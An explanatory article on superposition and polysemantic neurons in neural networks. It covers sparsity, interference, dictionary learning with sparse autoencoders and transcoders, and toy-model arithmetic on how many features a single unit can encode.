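# Superposition in single neurons: how sparsity and outlier activations limit the number of features

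## What are neurons, features, sparsity and superposition?

In the study of artificial neural networks, superposition means storing features along overlapping directions in a way that still lets a later layer, or a researcher, read each one. A layer that does this typically holds more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks that they trained on artificial data, and much later work uses their vocabulary. They wanted to explain polysemantic neurons, which are single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is related to older ideas, above all compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of measurements.

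### Neurons and features

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by learned weights, adds learned constants (the biases), and then usually applies a fixed function to each result separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each output number is the activation of one neuron. The m activations of a layer with m neurons form its activation vector, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

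Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use "neuron" only for a number that has already passed through the fixed function, while Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use it for the output of the linear step before. The narrower usage is helpful because a ReLU acts on each axis separately. This makes the axes special (a "privileged basis"), and there is some reason to expect training to line features up with them. Without such a function, one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have exactly the same network with completely different axes. The residual stream of a transformer, the running total that its layers read from and add to, can be rotated in this way.

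A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a text is Python code or that a word ends the phrase "Eiffel Tower". There is no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, "any function of the input", is too loose because it would admit arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property that people understand", is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding might find a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. They tentatively settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. The mathematics requires only that each feature have a direction in activation space and a number that is zero when the feature is absent.

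### Directions and readouts

Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the values of the d features on some input, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their directions. The additive feature model then takes the activation vector h to be

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … (one term for each of the d features).

Features may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, but the activations are a weighted sum of the feature values. Toy models are built this way, but for a trained language model the weighted sum is a hypothesis, and the feature directions are unknown and have to be estimated.

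A readout (or decoder) recovers a feature's value from h. The simplest one takes the inner product of h with the feature's own direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6. If feature 1 has the value 1 and feature 2 is absent, then h = (1, 0). The readout for feature 1 correctly gives 1, but the readout for feature 2 gives 0.6 instead of 0. This error is called interference, and it equals the inner product of the two directions times the value of the active feature. If the directions were at right angles, both the inner product and the interference would be zero.

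Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write the general case as a signal plus cross-talk. If v₁ is whatever vector the readout for feature 1 uses, then

v₁·h = (v₁·w₁)f₁ + (v₁·w₂)f₂ + (v₁·w₃)f₃ + …

where the first term is the signal and all the others are cross-talk. Nothing forces v₁ to equal w₁. In the example above, v₁ = (1, −0.75) is at right angles to w₂, and it reads feature 1 perfectly whether or not feature 2 is on; v₂ = (0, 1.25) does the same for feature 2. So overlap alone is not fatal. With a third feature the escape closes, though. In a plane, the only vector at right angles to two directions that lie on different lines is the zero vector, which reads nothing at all. The same goes for any layer with more features than neurons: no set of linear readouts can be clean for every feature on every input.

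The remaining options are to use a nonlinear readout or to rely on some inputs never occurring. A nonlinear readout can be as simple as an inner product followed by a bias and a ReLU, or it can be an optimisation, such as a search for a small set of active features that adds up to h. These readouts differ enormously in what they can recover, so a statement about how many features a layer "holds" means little until we know which readout it refers to.

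### Polysemanticity without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, with directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each feature now activates both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the inner product of the two directions is still zero, so each readout still returns exactly the right value. Whether a neuron is polysemantic therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though rotation leaves the overlap between feature directions unchanged.

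(A qualification for neurons behind a ReLU. The rotated example needs a negative activation, −0.71, which a ReLU would set to zero. More generally, if two directions have no negative entries and stand at right angles, they cannot share a neuron at all, because their inner product is a sum of terms that are each zero or positive. So the exact rotation belongs to places like the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues expect polysemanticity there with or without superposition, and find it more surprising behind a nonlinearity.)

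If d features each have a direction in a layer of m neurons, and d is larger than m, then at least one neuron must carry two or more features. Features can share neurons without each being spread over many of them. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. A text is rarely both, and the model may already have identified which type of text it is processing, so later layers can use that information to determine which feature activated the neuron.

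Papers use "superposition" in stricter and looser senses, so two papers can seem to disagree when they don't. Elhage and colleagues use it to mean having more features than dimensions. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) applies it to any two features whose inner product is not zero. Shi and colleagues require that every feature in the set overlap some other and that a single readout recover all of them to a stated accuracy. The pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is in superposition by the second and third definitions but not the first. The rotated pair is not in superposition by any of the three.

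A researcher who tries to understand a network by giving each neuron a single label will get wrong or incomplete labels for polysemantic neurons, whichever the cause. If the cause is a rotation, a better set of m axes exists and the researcher can look for it. If the cause is more features than neurons, no set of m axes is enough, and the researcher has to estimate the feature directions instead.

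### Three things called sparsity

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. In their example, red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red (red at 1/3, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3 each) because the three directions partly cancel, so one cannot tell from the point alone which colour went in. But if each colour can mix at most two of red, green and blue, the salmon pink is excluded and every point corresponds to only one colour.

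That restriction is feature sparsity, which means that few of the possible features are active on any one input. Write p for the probability that a given feature is active and k for the number active on one input. With d features, k averages d times p, so 100,000 features and p = 0.0003 give about 30 active at a time. If features were active independently, which is not quite true of real features, k would vary between inputs with a standard deviation of about 5.5 and mostly fall between 19 and 41. Some theorems use p and guarantee success with high probability. Others set a maximum for k and guarantee success on every input that stays within it. The second guarantee is stronger, but a layer can meet it only with fewer active features.

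Papers define sparsity in different ways. Elhage and colleagues use S, the probability that a feature is zero, so p = 1 − S and a sparsity of 0.99 means p = 0.01. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) follows the same convention. In compressed sensing, however, the "sparsity" of a vector is k, its number of nonzero entries, so a sparser vector has a lower "sparsity". Ivanitskiy and colleagues openly regret this terminology.

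Two other properties go by the same name.

- Neuron sparsity (or activation sparsity) means that few neurons fire on an input. One active feature whose direction runs across 1,000 neurons will move all 1,000 of them, so features can be sparse while neurons are not. The reverse is possible too: ten features that are always on, each with its own neuron in a layer of 1,000, leave 990 neurons silent.
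- Weight sparsity means that many of the learned weights are zero, and the same ones for every input. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) treats models of this kind as a separate line of research from models with sparse activations. An example is the method in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), which spreads a fixed number of weights over more neurons in order to reduce interference.

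Weight sparsity and neuron sparsity are properties of the network that a designer can change, but feature sparsity comes largely from the data, since most texts are not about Python, Paris or protein folding. Below, "sparsity" alone means feature sparsity.

### Two kinds of interference

The two overlapping directions from earlier, with inner product 0.6, can represent features A and B, each either on (value 1) or off (value 0). Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two ways the readout for A can go wrong. In alternating interference, only one feature is on, and the readout has to distinguish A from B, but B by itself makes A seem faintly present. In simultaneous interference, both are on and their contributions add up, so A seems stronger than it is.

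A threshold deals with the first. Subtract 0.6 from the readout, apply a ReLU, and multiply by 2.5 so that A alone comes back to 1:

| Features on | Correct value of A | Plain readout | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The false 0.6 is gone, but the error in the last row has grown from 0.6 to 1.5, because the rescaling that corrected the reading for A alone also stretched the readings above it. Correcting simultaneous interference requires a function that gives the same output for a middling reading (A only) and a high one (A and B), and a different output for a low one. A ReLU separates low readings from high ones, but its output keeps rising as the reading increases. A second ReLU could level off the output if features are strictly on or off, but if they vary in strength, no function of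 this readout alone can correct the error, since 1.6 might be A and B at strength 1 each, or A at strength 1.6 with B absent.

The sign of the overlap also matters. If the inner product were −0.6, B alone would push the readout for A down to −0.6, and a ReLU would turn that into the correct value of 0 without a bias. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe negative interference as free when only one feature is active. If both features were active, the readout for A would be 0.4 instead of 1, and a ReLU would not correct the error.

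How much harm each kind of interference does depends on how often it happens, which depends on sparsity. If two independent features are each on with probability p, the chance that exactly one is on is close to 2p when p is small, and the chance that both are on is p squared. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2023) calculates that for two features in opposite directions with p = 0.01, sharing is useful about 2% of the time and fails badly 0.01% of the time. At p = 0.0003, exactly one feature is on about 6,700 times as often as both. The benefit of representing a feature also shrinks only in proportion to p, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that whether sharing is worthwhile depends mostly on the harm from simultaneous interference. Features that can never occur together, such as two different phrases ending at the same word, avoid simultaneous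 interference entirely.

This arithmetic covers only one pair of features, so it understates the error in a large layer. With 100,000 features at p = 0.0003, any particular other feature is almost never on at the same time as A. But when A is on, about 30 other features are usually on too, and each one whose direction overlaps A's adds a small error to the readout.

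## Do neurons in trained networks respond to unrelated features?

The arithmetic so far assumed known features, but nobody knows the features of a trained network in advance. Researchers therefore record a neuron's activations over a large collection of texts or images and look for what the inputs with high activations have in common. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The number that do depends heavily on the layer and on how much of each neuron's activation range researchers examine.

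*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, describes a hypothetical clean neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes the neuron's value. The last condition matters because a neuron can correlate with a property that no later layer uses. Few studies check all three conditions.

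### Observations from before 2025

The standard example is unit 4e:55 of the vision network InceptionV1. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described how it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* adds cat legs to the list and reports that nobody has found a property shared by cats and cars that would explain the pairing. The evidence includes feature visualisations, which are images that an optimiser adjusts until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. These help to rule out the possibility that the neuron detects only cats and fires on photographs of cars because cats are sitting on them.

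Other early observations suggest that 4e:55 was not unusual. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues, who found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model had an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. It also cites Szegedy and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

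The same essay gives a much larger count for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-4, a later and stronger model, wrote short explanations of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half the variance of the neuron's activations, meaning predictions from the explanation had less than half the squared error of always guessing the neuron's average activation.

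The other 98% may have scored poorly for reasons other than polysemanticity. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or the neuron may respond to one thing that people have no short phrase for. But part of the shortfall probably comes from forcing several meanings into one description. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, built a system that splits a neuron's activations into separate meanings, describes each one, and revises the descriptions against the recorded activations. Its explanations matched the activations significantly better than descriptions written in a single pass.

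In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues instead started with a feature and looked for the neurons that respond to it. They labelled text for over 100 properties, such as its programming language or the part of speech of a word. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each property from a few neurons, sometimes only one. They used seven models of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

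Compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors" have a meaning that differs from that of the two words apart. For each of 21 such compounds, many single neurons in early layers distinguished the compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. But on a broader sample of text, the same neurons fired on many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven".

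In middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues used probes to find neurons that seem dedicated to the context of a whole passage, such as French text or patent documents. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on the word "return" only when the surrounding code is in the language Go. To test the causal effect of single neurons, they fixed each one at zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Zeroing the French neuron in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French by 8% and hardly changed the loss in other contexts. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, the loss on French rose by 0.2%.

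Even so, they did not declare these neurons monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, which could count as the same feature or as an exception. Rare features are a worse problem, because a random sample of text may not contain any examples of them. Base rates can also mislead. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, because far more tokens (words or pieces of words) fall outside titles. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which are at least related to titles.

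### Dictionaries with more features than neurons

Probes find only the features that researchers have thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a network with one wide middle layer. Researchers train it to reproduce a model's activation vectors, with a penalty for having many middle units active. Each middle unit has a direction in the space of neurons, which researchers treat as an estimate of one of the model's features. The full set of directions is called a dictionary.

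In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied this method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They describe a neuron in it that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of various sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron, in detail. They argue that the typical feature in this dictionary is interpretable, and that several they examined closely are functional units that match no single neuron.

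However, the researchers chose the dictionary size of 4,096 before training, so it does not measure how many features the layer holds. Dictionary sizes in the study ranged from 512 to 131,072. The experiment supports the claim that many more than 512 directions describe the layer more readably than its neurons do. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether the network is really composed of such features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact.

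In *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, Anders (2024) studied how a dictionary's features spread over individual neurons. He used an existing two-layer model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and an SAE with 32,768 features for the model's last layer of neurons. For each feature, he found the best-aligned neuron, the one with the largest entry in the feature's direction. Most neurons were best aligned with only a handful of features, but neuron 703 was the best-aligned neuron for 475 features.

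This does not mean that neuron 703 holds 475 features in any strong sense, because even the neuron best aligned with a feature may hold only a small share of it. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a feature's direction has length 1. The squares of the direction's 1,000 entries then add up to 1, and each square is the share of the direction that lies along one neuron. If one entry is 0.05 and all the others are about 0.032, the best-aligned neuron has a share of only 0.25%, and setting it to zero would change the feature's readout by that same 0.25%. The count for a neuron can also be too low, since a feature that lies 51% along one neuron and 49% along another counts only for the first.

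Anders labelled about 100 of the 475 features with the largest activations. Some were interpretable, responding to openings like "Once upon a time", exclamations or verbs ending in "-ing", but their directions had only small components along neuron 703. The features that lay substantially along it were harder to interpret. He also found that only features active on more than one token in 1,000 had most of their direction in one or a few neurons.

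Even the full dictionary of 32,768 features misses some of what the layer does, though it captures much of it. When Anders replaced the layer's real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's loss rose by about 25%, compared with 115% when he removed the activations altogether.

### Features that track single neurons

The results up to 2024 led many researchers to stop analyzing individual neurons and work with dictionaries instead. Two papers from 2026 argue that they switched too early.

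*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits, the small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. Its main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between the two verbs, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set all the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons, with a neuron counted separately at each word position, preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

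Neurons did worse than sparse autoencoders in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the layer's output, after a weight matrix had mixed its neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before that mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

Neurons in a small circuit can still respond to unrelated features. For example, a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text could work in the agreement circuit, and the test would not reveal its other role because none of the test sentences contains Korean. The result does show that a given behaviour need not involve a large fraction of the layer's neurons.

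*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) addresses the meaning of neurons more directly. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what inputs activate it, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the output. A neuron also has these two directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both its directions closely match those of the same neuron, typically with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 is an exact match.

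A study of 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models found that, in late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up between 5.9% of the dictionary (for the 1-billion-parameter model) and 37.1% (for the 27-billion-parameter model). They accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations because they fired, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. This fits what Anders saw in a far smaller model, where only frequent features lay mostly along a few neurons.

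Neurons match their features in their activations as well as in their weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski used each neuron's activation to predict when its feature would fire, and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on a random token where it does not. The median AUC was at least 0.977, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

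That is a close match, but it still allows the neuron to activate strongly on many tokens where the feature is absent. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000, an AUC of 0.977 means that, on average, about 23 of the other 999 tokens activate the neuron more strongly than a token on which the feature fires. In the one layer where Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the rates, the typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron. The feature could therefore be tracking one of several things the neuron responds to.

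The answer also depends on what counts as one neuron. In these models a neuron's activation is a product of two quantities, so it can be strongly positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, which is reasonable because they have opposite effects on the output. But if a neuron's positive activations represent one feature and its negative activations represent an unrelated one, this method counts it as two monosemantic units, where older studies would have counted it as one polysemantic neuron.

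Their findings also cast doubt on the features that match no neuron. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random starting points, and looked for features that appeared in both. With a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred. If most of a dictionary changes when one retrains it, its size says little about how many features the model has. (The share of neuron features is not a fixed property of the model either. When they started the training of a transcoder from neuron directions, the fraction of encoder directions at least moderately similar to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%.)

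Early layers are an exception. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of neuron features starts near zero and passes 50% only around the middle of the network. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the most heavily shared neurons in early layers, using a different method.

### Top activations and the rest of the range

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this method can go badly wrong. They gave two annotators the ten sentences that most activated a given unit of the language model BERT and asked whether the sentences shared a pattern. As controls, they used random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the units) and random sets of ten sentences.

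| What selected the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| a single unit | 25 | 80% |
| a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| chance | 29 | 14% |

Random directions produced coherent lists of top examples just as often as single units did, so a coherent list was no evidence that a unit was special. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. For unit 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia described historical events with their dates. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four collections of text.

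They trace the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction form a cluster on one theme. Different collections of sentences occupy different regions of the space, so this cluster differs between collections.

This result may not extend to all neurons. The units in this study are coordinates of BERT's final summary of a sentence, not neurons read directly after a nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect features to line up with them. The context neurons of Gurnee and colleagues also passed tests that a random direction may well fail, including one that sets the neuron to zero. But top examples can mislead for ordinary neurons too. Gurnee and colleagues ran the early-layer neuron that fires on "prime factors" over 10 billion tokens, and 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning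 with "Schönhe", so someone who read only those examples would have taken it for a German-word neuron.

Neurons generally seem more mixed when their lower activations are examined as well as their highest. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided the activations of each neuron in an image network into five ranges and searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched each range. One neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Mu and Andreas had earlier judged 31% of neurons polysemantic from their highest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons over all five ranges and judged about 85% polysemantic.

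The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. La Rosa and colleagues judged by hand which concepts were related, and they call the figures only an indication. The method also usually gave the lowest range vague labels such as "black or blue or grey", which it assigned in untrained networks too. If such a label differs from the label of a higher range, the neuron does not necessarily respond to a second concept.

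In 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same tendency in a language model. They scored each unit by how distinctive the texts that activate it are. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the sample included only the strongest activations. When it covered the whole range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) claim roughly that different concepts occupy different ranges of one neuron's activation, which would let a readout separate them by strength alone. They recorded units of several language models on texts from labelled categories, such as world news, sports, business and technology. For the most responsive units, each category's activations formed a bell-shaped distribution around their own average, with what they describe as limited overlap between categories.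 The overlap was greater for less responsive units and substantial in early layers.

Their intervention is a better test than the shapes of the curves. To erase one category, they set selected units to zero, either always or only when the activation fell within that category's range. In Llama 3.2 3B on news topics, both methods cut accuracy on the target category by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points when the units were always set to zero and by 48 points when they were set to zero only within the range. Restricting the intervention to a range helped, but a 48-point loss is hard to explain if the ranges barely overlap.

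Another reason for caution is that Haider and colleagues use topic labels as their concepts and coordinates of the model's running state as their neurons. Every news article in the data has exactly one topic. A coordinate that receives many small contributions will tend to show a bell curve for each topic, with somewhat different averages, and this could happen even if the coordinate stores none of the topics as features. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) concludes instead that a neuron's groups of concepts overlap across activation levels and merely become more uniform as the activation rises. On balance, activation strength seems to give partial information about which concept is present, with more information near the top of the range.

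### When shared neurons are evidence of superposition

A polysemantic neuron could result from superposition, from a rotation of the axes, or from training that favours shared neurons even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. Demonstrating superposition therefore requires showing that the overlapping features remain readable. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the phrase "social security" in an early layer. They found three neurons that each fire on the phrase and on many other things, some of which activate a single neuron more strongly than the phrase does. These other triggers mostly differ between the three neurons, so adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. They believed this was the first such example in a real language model.

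A probe may need several neurons to detect a feature even when each neuron has a single meaning, so needing several does not prove superposition. For example, a model might detect athletes with one neuron for each sport, or a living female footballer with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "football". In both cases a probe would do badly with one neuron and well with several. One can recognise the athlete case by checking that only one of the neurons fires for each person. This check does not help with the footballer, because all three neurons fire together, as they would in superposition.

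Even if some neurons each respond to a single feature, the remaining features can still be in superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, each of them rare, and checked whether the unit that best detected each phrase responded more strongly to that phrase than to anything else. The best transcoder feature did so for 75.6% of the phrases, while the best neuron did so for almost none. Yet the neurons detected the phrases with an average AUC of 0.988, so the information was present in neurons that responded most strongly to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses the phrase features that the transcoder finds.

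They also report results for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. Each of its layers contains many small subnetworks and uses only a few of them for a given token. A single neuron matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases. This fits the explanation that a shortage of neurons forces rare phrases to share them, although the model also differs from the others in other ways.

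## How many features can a single unit carry on its own?

When a unit responds to both cats and cars, a later layer may not be able to tell which was present. In the "social security" example, Gurnee and colleagues needed to combine three neurons to single out the phrase. A unit read by itself can carry two rare features almost without error if its value can be negative as well as positive. It can carry more with a more elaborate readout, up to a limit set by its precision.

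### Two features with opposite signs

Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are each independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. The unit's value is h = f₁ − f₂, so the first feature raises it and the second lowers it. The readouts for the first and second features are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The unit itself has no ReLU, since that would erase the second feature. A coordinate of the residual stream fits this description, and so do the Gemma neurons whose activations can take either sign.

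| Features on | Probability | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only the last row contributes, so the average total error is 2p². If the unit instead stores the first feature exactly and the second is always read as 0, the error is 1 whenever the second feature is on, or p on average. Sharing the unit is better when 2p² is less than p, so when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the average error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, which is 50 times larger.

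Shi and colleagues work through this example in their survey and point out that the alternative is a little too weak. A readout with no information about the second feature can output the feature's average, p, instead of 0. That lowers the error from p to p(1 − p), so sharing with the ReLU readout gives a lower error only when p is below 1/3, which makes little difference for rare features.

A linear readout does much worse. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), and because the features are independent, the variance of h is twice that. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p), since f₂ contributes nothing to it. The share of a feature's variance that the best linear readout explains is the squared correlation:

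[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2.

The p cancels, so greater sparsity doesn't help a linear readout. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which rises by only a half when f₁ turns on and falls by a half when the other feature does. Half of each feature's variance remains as error, for a total of p(1 − p). Storing one feature and guessing the average of the other gives the same total error, so sharing the unit gains nothing with a linear readout. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01.

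*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for features like these, which a non-linear readout can recover to a stated accuracy but no linear readout can. So a feature may be present even if a linear probe for it scores poorly.

Some nonlinear readouts work less well. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* repeated the experiment with other functions in place of the ReLU, and models with tanh barely shared the unit among features. Tanh turns a negative reading into a negative output, but the correct value for an absent feature is 0.

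### The exact loss for two features

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, an active feature's strength is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If only one feature is active, the opposite-sign code still recovers its strength exactly. If both are active, for example at 0.9 and 0.2, then h = 0.7 and the readings are 0.7 and 0, so each is off by the smaller strength.

Suppose the unit is h = W₁f₁ + W₂f₂ and the readouts are ReLU(W₁h) and ReLU(W₂h). Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for three choices of weights: (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each drop a feature, and (1, −1). In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found the exact expected loss for every pair of weights, leaving out the bias. He treated the inputs on which a feature is zero as separate point masses, and removed each ReLU by integrating only over the inputs that make its argument positive.

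The full loss surface has a minimum that is not among the three candidates. When features are active often and both matter, the best weights can be W₁ ≈ W₂ ≈ 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime. Both readouts then return the average of the two features, (f₁ + f₂)/2, so they don't show which one was active.

The losses for two equally important features can be calculated by hand. The mean square of an active feature is 1/3, so dropping one feature gives a loss of p/3. Representing the two with opposite signs causes an error only when both are active, which gives an average loss of p²/3. The averaging solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4.

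| p | One feature dropped (1, 0) | Opposite signs (1, −1) | Confused (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.098 |

Averaging the two features works better than giving them opposite signs once p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. If the weights (1, −1) can be scaled together, the crossover moves to about 0.58. The average is a decent estimate of each feature when both are nearly always on, but when they are rare, it is off by half the value of whichever feature is present.

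McGrath also found that, as sparsity changes, the best weights move gradually from dropping a feature to storing it with the opposite sign. But the change between opposite signs and confusion appears to be abrupt. In some settings the loss has two separate minima, and the range of starting weights that leads to the better one can be much smaller than the range that leads to the other. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) later gave a formula for the loss with more features and units, in the limit where exactly one feature is active on every input.

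### Why a third feature fails

There are only two signs, so at least two of any three features must push h in the same direction. Suppose h = f₁ − f₂ + f₃, again with on/off features. Then h is 1 when only the first feature is on and also when only the third is, so in each case the readout of the other feature is 1 when it should be 0. Ignoring the rarer inputs with several features on, the total error is 2p, while dropping the third feature gives an error of p. Halving both readouts reduces the total to p, the same as dropping the third feature.

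The two-feature code makes errors only when two features are active, so its errors shrink with p². Here, a single active feature is enough to cause an error. The error from sharing and the error from dropping are therefore both proportional to p, and making the features rarer doesn't change which is larger.

Unequal weights do not let a single unit carry a third feature. If the third feature has weight 2, it produces h = 2, and ReLU(h − 1) distinguishes it from the first. But the readout for the first feature would have to return 1 at h = 1 and 0 at h = 2, and a ReLU that has started to rise cannot fall again as h increases.

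### Powers of two

A readout that can rise and fall removes this obstacle. If three on/off features have weights 1, 2 and 4, so that h = f₁ + 2f₂ + 4f₃, each of their eight combinations produces a different value from 0 to 7. For example, h is 5 only when the first and third features are on and the second is off. This idealises Haider and colleagues' proposal that different concepts occupy different ranges of one neuron's activation. The code stays exact even if every feature is on half the time, so it does not rely on sparsity.

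With n features, however, the unit needs 2ⁿ distinguishable levels, and the readouts become complicated. The feature with weight 4 is on exactly when h is 4 or more, so ReLU(h − 3) − ReLU(h − 4) reads it correctly at all eight values. The feature with weight 1 is on at 1, 3, 5 and 7 and off in between, so its readout is a zigzag, which takes seven ReLUs in a single layer. With n features, reading the feature with weight 1 takes 2ⁿ − 1 ReLUs, or 1,023 for ten features.

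A deeper readout needs less computation because it can find the feature with the largest weight, subtract that feature's contribution from h, and repeat with the next. Mathematicians use this technique, called bit extraction, to prove what ReLU networks can compute. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) describes its two parts, an encoding that packs a string of digits into one real number and a network that unpacks it. In *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020), the unpacking network for r binary digits has depth 3 and width 2^(r+1) + 1, which is 2,049 for ten digits. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) notes that other constructions keep the width fixed and rely on depth.

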